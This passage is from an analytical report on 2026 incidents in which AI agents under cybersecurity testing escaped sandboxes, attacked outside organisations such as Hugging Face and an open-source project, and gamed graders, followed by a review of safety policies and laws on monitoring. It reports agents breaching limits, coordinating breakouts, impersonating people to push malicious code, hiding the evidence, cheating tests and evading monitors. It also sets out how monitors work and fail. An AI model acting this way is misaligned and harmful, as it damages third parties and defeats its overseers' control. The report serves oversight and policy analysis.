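A day would have been long enough to stop the tests. But OpenAI designed its retrospective reviews knowing what had gone wrong, and tuned the monitor it used for them to recognise the types of behaviour in the incident. A monitor without that advantage might have done worse. The finding also depends on the people the monitor paged being willing to stop the run, and in June the staff on call had decided not to after a network alert. They might have stopped it if the alert had been more specific and identified an attempt to leave the sandbox.

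OpenAI also created a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that its agents were attempting in July. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products instead of the bare set-up it normally used to test research models. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report.

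This is evidence for better instructions rather than for monitoring. It suggests that testers removed more than the measurement required, since a model told to stay within bounds can still attack its assigned target. Even the much lower rate is not zero, and in July the agents shared discoveries, so one agent that found a way out could help many others. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

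Some agents refused to join in, and one of them wrote that the activity on the message board was clearly unethical. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems but did so after a different agent posted "GO". A developer who relies on a model's good behaviour in a test like this therefore needs nearly every copy of the model to behave well.

### What outsiders criticised

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour.

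Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two outside organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but begins after the internal team's May observations, the June decision not to stop the run and the July outage. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes in that earlier period, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing those mistakes.

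In Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier said he thought OpenAI had simply "screwed up really badly" and that AI companies needed much better security. He rejected some people's suspicion that companies publicised such incidents to show how powerful their models were. Security experts at the advisory firm IANS objected more broadly, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), that the report leaves open what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

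### Internet access left on at AISI

AISI knew that the models in its test could in principle use their live internet access to harm somebody. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it gave them this access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

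Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

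Going by the figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate probably overstates how often the model would start misbehaving on its own, because one agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The runs were meant to be separate, but agents could pass information between them over the open internet, much as they had through the package service at OpenAI.

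AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it included no instructions on how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

### How the incidents came to light

| Test | Internet access | How the incident came to light | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
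| Anthropic's models at Irregular | On by mistake | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three months |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | On by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI | OpenAI gave no date for the intrusion |
| OpenAI's own tests | Blocked, but the models got through | A security alert about OpenAI's systems | Eight days from the first break-in at Hugging Face |
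| AISI's tests | On deliberately | General security monitoring | Up to three days |

AISI had the weakest containment but found its problem soonest. Its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI was partly lucky, because an agent that used an ordinary connection might have attracted less attention. Its monitoring was not designed to follow the tests, and AISI thinks a purpose-built monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier. Even so, general monitoring limited the incident to a few days. At Irregular, where both companies thought the test environment was closed off, an intrusion went unnoticed for months.

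### The environment or the model?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to do what people intend), and stressed that the models had false information about their surroundings. By the end of August, it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits Opus 4.7's behaviour better.

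OpenAI also found that its models had learned in training to cheat on tasks, search their surroundings for unintended tools and leave messages for one another, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. During the July tests, they were mostly looking for the answers online. Many had already obtained the flag by cheating but kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this.

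In all these tests, agents turned to real systems when the intended task seemed too hard or impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At Irregular, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated targets. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. A broken task is therefore a warning sign in itself, though Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some AISI runs where it had everything it needed.

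Anthropic tested part of this explanation by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This supports the idea that flawed training makes such behaviour more likely, but it doesn't show how much flawed training contributed to the incidents.

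The evidence is mixed on whether newer models behave more safely. At Irregular, only the newest of the three Claude models stopped once it recognised a real target, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Later, in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

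### The new rules for test environments

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Before they resumed, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

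The prompt has to state which targets and actions are allowed, and it should phrase limits as instructions. If the internet connection turns out to be open, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear instruction, while "You do not have internet access" is false. During the run, a monitor that has been given these limits tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds the limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

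Checking the connection would very likely have prevented the incidents at Irregular. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the connection was properly closed until the models found new flaws. A supervised escape attempt might have revealed some of those flaws. At AISI, checking would not have helped because the connection was meant to be open. Only real-time monitoring would have helped in every case, a strong argument for keeping it on even when the other precautions look sound.

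Anthropic now runs a classifier of this kind on its internal cybersecurity tests. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several wrong settings that models had used, but none had led to damage outside the sandbox.

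OpenAI now requires monitoring during all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) if the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, the rule has also covered every use of its stronger Astra models with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

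The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstates this by calling it "a fifth of the machine", because the figure applies only to the model use that OpenAI monitors. Still, 20% is far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's newer classifiers add to ordinary conversations. OpenAI said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also found that Astra might meet its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

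Under OpenAI's new rule, whether a test needs monitoring depends on the model's ability and whether it has tools. This is an important improvement on its earlier practice, because a mistaken belief that the sandbox is sealed is no longer a reason to turn monitoring off. The ability threshold is less suited to accidents like those at Irregular, where the models needed only basic techniques, because a weaker model below the threshold could still get through an open connection. Someone also has to judge how capable an unfinished model is, and its ability may rise during training.

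The monitor may miss things. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI's system also examines the models' actions and internal activity, which should help it catch a model that writes nothing suspicious.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer controls on what a connection can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that tasks have a solution. Its Zero Energy tests, published in December, showed the value of using several precautions together. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026), a Romanian press report, says that AISI kept the internet off and separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the test. So although AISI missed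 a router error during five months of design, the error did not put anyone outside the test at risk. AISI plans to correct it in the next version.

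## What do company safety policies and laws allow developers to skip?

OpenAI set its own rule for which of its tests to monitor, and changed it after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Decisions like this mostly fall under safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The policies are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

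### Anthropic's lost requirement

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model's abilities determined which safeguards it needed. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of a dangerous ability, it had to treat the model as having that ability. As an exception for certain deployments, Anthropic could give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if it set criteria for choosing them and showed that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans.

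This test was demanding because Anthropic had to compare the substitute controls with the safeguards they replaced, and trusting the customer was not enough. An earlier plan, from October 2024, had put more weight on vetting alone. Under that plan, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, a check of the partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its work would serve as a "compensating control".

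When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the requirement to show that its controls on exempt customers are as good as the classifiers those customers avoid. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, including access controls for exempt users. Anthropic therefore still has to keep its safeguards as a whole at least as robust as before. Dropping the requirement is still a loss, because Anthropic's evidence for its vetting was always much thinner than its evidence for its classifiers.

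The new policy puts more weight on how people use a model. One of its thresholds covers sabotage by the model itself. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if the model also has some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A developer could argue that a model without such access falls below the threshold, which amounts to saying that a step in the route to harm is missing. Anthropic recommends that developers whose systems meet the threshold make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. It expects early arguments to rest mostly on what the models cannot do, and later ones to also need internal monitoring or restrictions.

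Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

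Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the published risk report omits information readers would need to judge it. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. About once a year, another firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, generally in its next risk report, which comes out every three to six months. The public could therefore learn of a bad decision to relax monitoring months after Anthropic made it. Employees might notice sooner, because at least 200 of them see the full report and all staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

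### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that create new risks of severe harm, for instance in biology and chemistry. In a separate May 2026 document on how it meets new laws, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

At OpenAI, too, a model's ability is the main trigger for safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" level needs them before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. How the model will be used matters when OpenAI chooses the safeguards, because one option is to restrict access to trusted users. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. According to The Decoder, approval decisions rest on two reports, one about what the model can do and one about how well the safeguards work.

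OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the framework's release, approved of the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards mostly specify no level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. The objection is fair, because a standard of sufficiency lets OpenAI accept vetting in place of a classifier without comparing the two. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

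The gap between the two levels became important in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Safeguards at that level apply during development, so finishing them before launch was no longer enough. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also adopted a rule that it must monitor every use of an Astra model with tools.

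### Google DeepMind's exceptions

Google DeepMind is the most explicit of the three about what it may skip. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main routes the company foresees. The framework also sets lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable because the model should lack the ability to contribute much to such harm.

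If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development. The company's reason is that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model at these levels. As with vetted customers, these measures make misuse less likely but still possible.

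In a footnote, Google DeepMind also allows itself to skip the assessment of a model's dangerous abilities before a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers. This is easier to defend because the internal body that approves the release has to find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model's abilities have reached a dangerous level. The argument for release therefore has to depend on who the testers are and what they can do with the model, rather than on the model being weak.

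For releases in general, the company may consider the scale of the deployment, because a small private one may pose much less risk than a public one. It may also consider whether a rival's public model offers the same ability with weaker safeguards. In that case an attacker could use the rival's model instead, but this has no bearing on whether the company's own deployment has a route to harm.

Google DeepMind's rules are stricter for misalignment. Once a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight, the company periodically assesses the risk it poses, including from high-risk internal uses. If the risk would be unacceptable without further safeguards, the company adds some, for example by monitoring the model's written reasoning. But here too, the requirement to reduce the risk to an acceptable level does not cover further development. Google DeepMind could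 classify a test like OpenAI's in July as development, and this part of the framework would then not clearly require a monitor.

Google DeepMind assigns approval to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who sits on it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

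### Comparison with a safe model under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

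Signatories to the Code must normally have independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent evaluation for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk process with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and the Code treats this condition as met if the signatory built that model.

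The signatory then needs three kinds of evidence about the new model. First, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Third, the signatory must know of no difference between the two models in design, abilities, inclinations, safeguards or access to tools that would materially increase the risk.

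The provision suits a company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. If the larger model could not help someone build a weapon, the smaller one probably can't either, and a second full investigation would add little. But any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second model. The company may also be relying on an older model that nobody assessed to the Code's standard. Benchmark scores don't show whether the new model is connected to new tools. A model scores the same on a biology test whether or not it can send email, so the company has to catch that difference when it compares the two models' tools.

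The company makes the comparison itself, but it must justify the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand more documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model.

### Narrow tasks under Article 6(3)

The AI Act has separate rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Systems on its high-risk list must keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, and their providers must monitor them after sale. Article 6(3) takes a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of the following:

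- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls within one of the listed uses.

In a company that uses AI to handle job applications, a program that copies names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form does a narrow procedural task. A program that ranks the applicants does not qualify, because it influences who gets an interview. It would also be ruled out because it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A listed system that does this is always high-risk, however small its task.

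This is the closest the Act comes to a rule that allows less monitoring of a system because of what it does. But the rule concerns the system's influence on a decision and doesn't ensure that the system is secure. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV that make the form-filling program invent a degree. The provider should therefore test for this attack before it stops keeping logs, even if the law no longer requires them.

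The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must write down its assessment before selling the system and show it to national authorities if they ask. An authority that suspects a mistake can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the provider to register an exempt system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration but keeping the written assessment. Without registration, it would be harder for outsiders to find out who had used the exception.

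Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A recruitment firm that misclassified its ranking program in early December 2026 would have almost a year before the mistake put it in breach of those rules.

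### Does the research exemption cover tests that escape?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked other organisations. If they are right, the Act's rules on powerful models did not apply to some of the least monitored uses of those models in 2026.

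The AI Act's text supports arguments both for and against exempting work done before release. The exemption is broad, and it sensibly lets a laboratory experiment without completing the paperwork for a product. But developers must also assess systemic risks that come from a model's development, a requirement that would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulation, which does not describe a model that breaks out of a simulation well. The exemption also gives less protection to a company that tests a model it already sells. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers outside the EU, including those in the United States, must comply when their work falls outside the research exceptions.

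A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. Whether the Act applies therefore depends on how the test turns out. A developer that believes its sandbox is sealed will also believe that the Act does not apply, and will learn otherwise only after an escape. OpenAI also relied on the belief that its sandbox was sealed when it left the monitor off.

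Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that, according to people who described the Commission's thinking, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would be a better basis, because the Commission would have to ask what the developer knew before the test and whether it had good reason to trust the sandbox. A careful developer whose sandbox failed would then be in a better position than a careless one whose models happened to stay inside.

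The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August without naming the companies. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had found them insufficient. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

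Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Proceedings could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, in which case a court may have to decide what the exemption covers.

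### California's rule on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models, even if a model never escapes or reaches the market. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

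SB 53 does not specify which internal uses a developer must monitor. A company could state in its framework that it leaves sealed tests unmonitored, explain why, and comply by doing what it wrote. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks. A company therefore risks a penalty if it promises monitoring and then skips it, but it can avoid that risk by promising less.

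Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as one if it causes death or injury. An incident can also count if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company in this way. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which matters because they may be the only people who know that a monitor is off.

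### Who decides, and who can check

In each of these arrangements, the developer makes the first judgment and can usually act on it without asking anyone outside the company. The arrangements differ more in who can challenge that judgment later.

| Rule | What can justify lighter treatment | Who decides | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Low ability, limited use or trusted users | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, Trust and staff, with outside reviewers in some cases |
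| OpenAI's framework | Low ability, or access limited to trusted users | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Board, and outsiders whom OpenAI invites |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Low ability, internal use or a small release | An internal governance body | Outsiders whom Google DeepMind involves |
| EU Code of Practice | Similarity to a safe reference model | The developer | The AI Office |
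| Article 6(3) | A narrow or preparatory task without profiling | The provider | National authorities |
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's published framework allows | The developer | California's attorney general, with help from whistleblowers |

The AI Office has the strongest powers over the developers of the largest models, since it can demand evidence and run its own evaluations. Just before those powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the unit had only 36 people. They can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers to report breaches confidentially.

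The office is right to ask about environments that models can't break out of, but a written answer is weak evidence. Until late July, Anthropic could have mistakenly told a regulator, in good faith, that Irregular's test environments had no internet access.

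## Which changes can open a route to harm that was absent?

Anthropic was wrong about Irregular's test environments from the start. A developer can also be right that there is no route to harm and reduce its monitoring, but then a change can open a route a few months later. The developer may not notice, because the model keeps working as before and the monitor that would have raised an alert is off.

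### Changes the developer makes

A more capable model can open a route to harm that was closed only because the old model could not complete one of the steps. OpenAI wrote that the set-ups of outside tests in July 2026, combined with the growing abilities of recent models, had let its models' activity spread beyond the intended boundaries. Growing ability explains AISI's incident better than Irregular's, where a basic attack was enough.

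Inability arguments are especially likely to go out of date, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developer does not share. Google DeepMind held that a scheming model would need both expert-level stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances), and that Gemini lacked at least one. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness also makes a product more useful. The company would therefore be working to add an ability that its safety argument relied on the model lacking.

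A new tool or connector gives the model a way to act, as when the lawyer's email agent gained a web tool. It can also reduce the ability the model needs to cause harm. The reviewers divided an internal deployment into eleven components, including the model, its memory, its tools and the people who supervise it, and concluded that Google DeepMind had tested only the model. They reasoned that a memory can gradually supply facts about the model's surroundings that it would otherwise have to work out. They did not test this by experiment, but it is a good reason to repeat ability tests when someone adds a memory to an unchanged model.

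Internet access restores two steps in a route to harm, because the model can send data out and read text from strangers. It may also let the model find tools that nobody gave it. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to try to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet, but the attempt failed.

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability, as a single correct demonstration did in the sandbagging exercise. It can also weaken refusals, and the clearest evidence of this comes from the Claude model that Anthropic trained on environments where it could cheat. The model attacked other organisations in cybersecurity simulations, gave a grader advice on building biological weapons to satisfy it, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. When Anthropic ran the same simulations on the model from before this training, it misbehaved less.

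Anthropic deliberately chose flawed environments, so fine-tuning a model on ordinary insurance claims would probably do much less damage. But a developer that relies on a model's refusals should retest them after any fine-tuning.

Training can also make a monitor less useful. Anthropic found that several wrong settings had caused some of its training runs to accidentally train on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might then miss more, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

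A new app or interface for the model may lack a safeguard that existing ones have. For example, Claude Cowork's sandbox shut out customers' security software. In 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping an inventory of the models it runs on each app or interface and to testing whether its safeguards work consistently across them.

Adding users can open a route to harm by giving access to somebody with bad intentions. This can happen without anyone rewriting the safety argument, because a company that extends a tool from one team to all its employees can still truthfully call the deployment internal. Google DeepMind's argument, for example, covered "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant Google DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

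### Changes that happen around the deployment

A supplier's change can restore almost any missing step in a route to harm. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that another company owns and can update without notice. The aviation industry freezes certified software, but the application's owner may be unable to freeze the model version it tested. Suppliers also change the checks around the model. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on some plans, a classifier could replace the person a firm had counted on to approve each risky command. Anthropic announced the change, but the person who wrote the firm's safety argument may not have seen the announcement.

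A newly found software flaw can open a route that the developer thought it had blocked, as happened with OpenAI's package service. A firewall flaw can't open a network route on a server that has no network hardware.

New attack methods also threaten blocked routes more than absent ones. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks against its protected models to be available on at most about one day in every five to ten. It thought it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days but might need weeks or months to fix a fundamental weakness. A customer that relies on those classifiers can therefore expect some days when a public jailbreak gets past them.

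A developer can schedule its own changes but has to react to changes made by others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) allows a month for the developer to notice and address a rising risk, but describes that figure as an arbitrary placeholder. A developer that wants to use such an argument needs to measure its own reaction time, for instance by holding drills.

### Why small changes get through

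Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has turned off the monitor that looks for signs of an attack on outside computers. In June the network team lets staff read email on the three terminals, which seems harmless because the model can only put text on a screen. In September the software team gives the model a tool that runs small programs, to graph blood results. This also seems harmless because the server has no internet connection. Together, the two changes may let a program on the server send traffic out through a terminal. Neither team knows that the monitor is off, or that the hospital turned it off because of how the terminals and the model were set up in the spring.

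The usual review might not catch a change that opens a route to harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that engineers check whether an infrastructure change works, but not whether it would help an attacker, and that a system as large as Google's cloud has too many changes for anyone to check each one for this. The reviewers had in mind weaknesses planted by a misaligned model, but an honest engineer in a hurry can just as easily create one by widening a firewall rule. The reviewers also consider it highly plausible that, in an organisation without strong oversight, users would gradually give an AI system more freedom and supervise it less because it does good work.

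A single accepted change can cause great harm, as two of the reviewers' examples from outside AI show. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected 8.5 million Windows computers.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it was using, rebuilt its review process, and required each repaired environment to pass a new certification. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

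### A list of conditions

The hospital could have avoided its problem by writing down what its decision depended on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how to do this in a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case treats each pathway to harm separately. For each step of the argument, it records "warrants" (what the step depends on) and "defeaters" (what could show that a claim is wrong). The hospital's list can be shorter, but someone must be responsible for each condition on it.

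| Condition | Harm it rules out | What would end it | Who must report the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server connects only to three terminals, which connect to nothing else | Attack on an outside computer | A new cable, a wireless card, or email on a terminal | Network team |
| The model can only put text on a screen | Attack on an outside computer | A tool that runs code or sends data | Software team |
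| The model sees one patient's file at a time | Theft of other patients' records | A memory, or a search across files | Records team |
| Passwords work only at the terminals | Misuse by a thief outside the building | Remote login | IT support |

Either of the first two conditions may be enough to prevent the attack, but reassessing when one of them ends is safer than waiting for both to end. The hospital can leave the model's version off the list for these harms, because its argument doesn't depend on the model being weak. If the hospital had chosen a small model because that model lacked the knowledge to help with weapons, the version would be the most important entry for that harm.

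A list helps only if somebody acts when something on it changes. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend naming the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. In May 2025 Anthropic did some of this for its safeguards against biological and similar weapons. It committed to having its Responsible Scaling Officer reconsider the case for those safeguards before it released a significantly different model, put an existing model on a new product surface, or offered a form of access, such as fine-tuning, that could make safeguards harder to enforce. Anthropic also promised to review the whole case at least once a year, in addition to its 30-day deadline to investigate and act on changes that could materially weaken the case.

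Reassessing before the change is the more useful of these commitments. Thirty days may be reasonable for revising a classifier, but it is too long to leave a monitor off once the reason for turning it off no longer holds. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after responders saw that the isolation was failing. A better rule would be to turn the monitor back on as soon as a condition fails and investigate afterwards.

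A vague trigger for updating a safety case is easy to ignore. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's promise that it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", because the developer does not explain what would make an update necessary. A specific trigger, such as "the model gains a tool that can send data", leaves much less room to argue about whether it has been met.

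Some changes will go unnoticed and so won't set off any trigger, which is why the decision should also have an expiry date. Google DeepMind meant its argument to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months, but the reviewers objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable criteria. No single period suits every deployment. The findings from a physical inspection of a sealed server could reasonably stay valid longer than those from a test of what the newest model can't do. When the date passes, monitoring should resume unless somebody has renewed the decision.

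### Safeguards that are on by default

An expiry date works better if the monitor is on by default than if an employee has to remember to restore it. The system that runs the model would turn the monitor off only for a configuration with a current approval. Before each session, that system could compare the model's version, tools and network settings with the approved list. If anything differed, it would either run the session with the monitor on or not start it. If someone forgot to renew an approval, the monitor would use some extra computation, but the safeguard would stay in place.

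At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was working on something similar. It was building controls into its internal system for running models, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those it introduced after the July incidents. It had already set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

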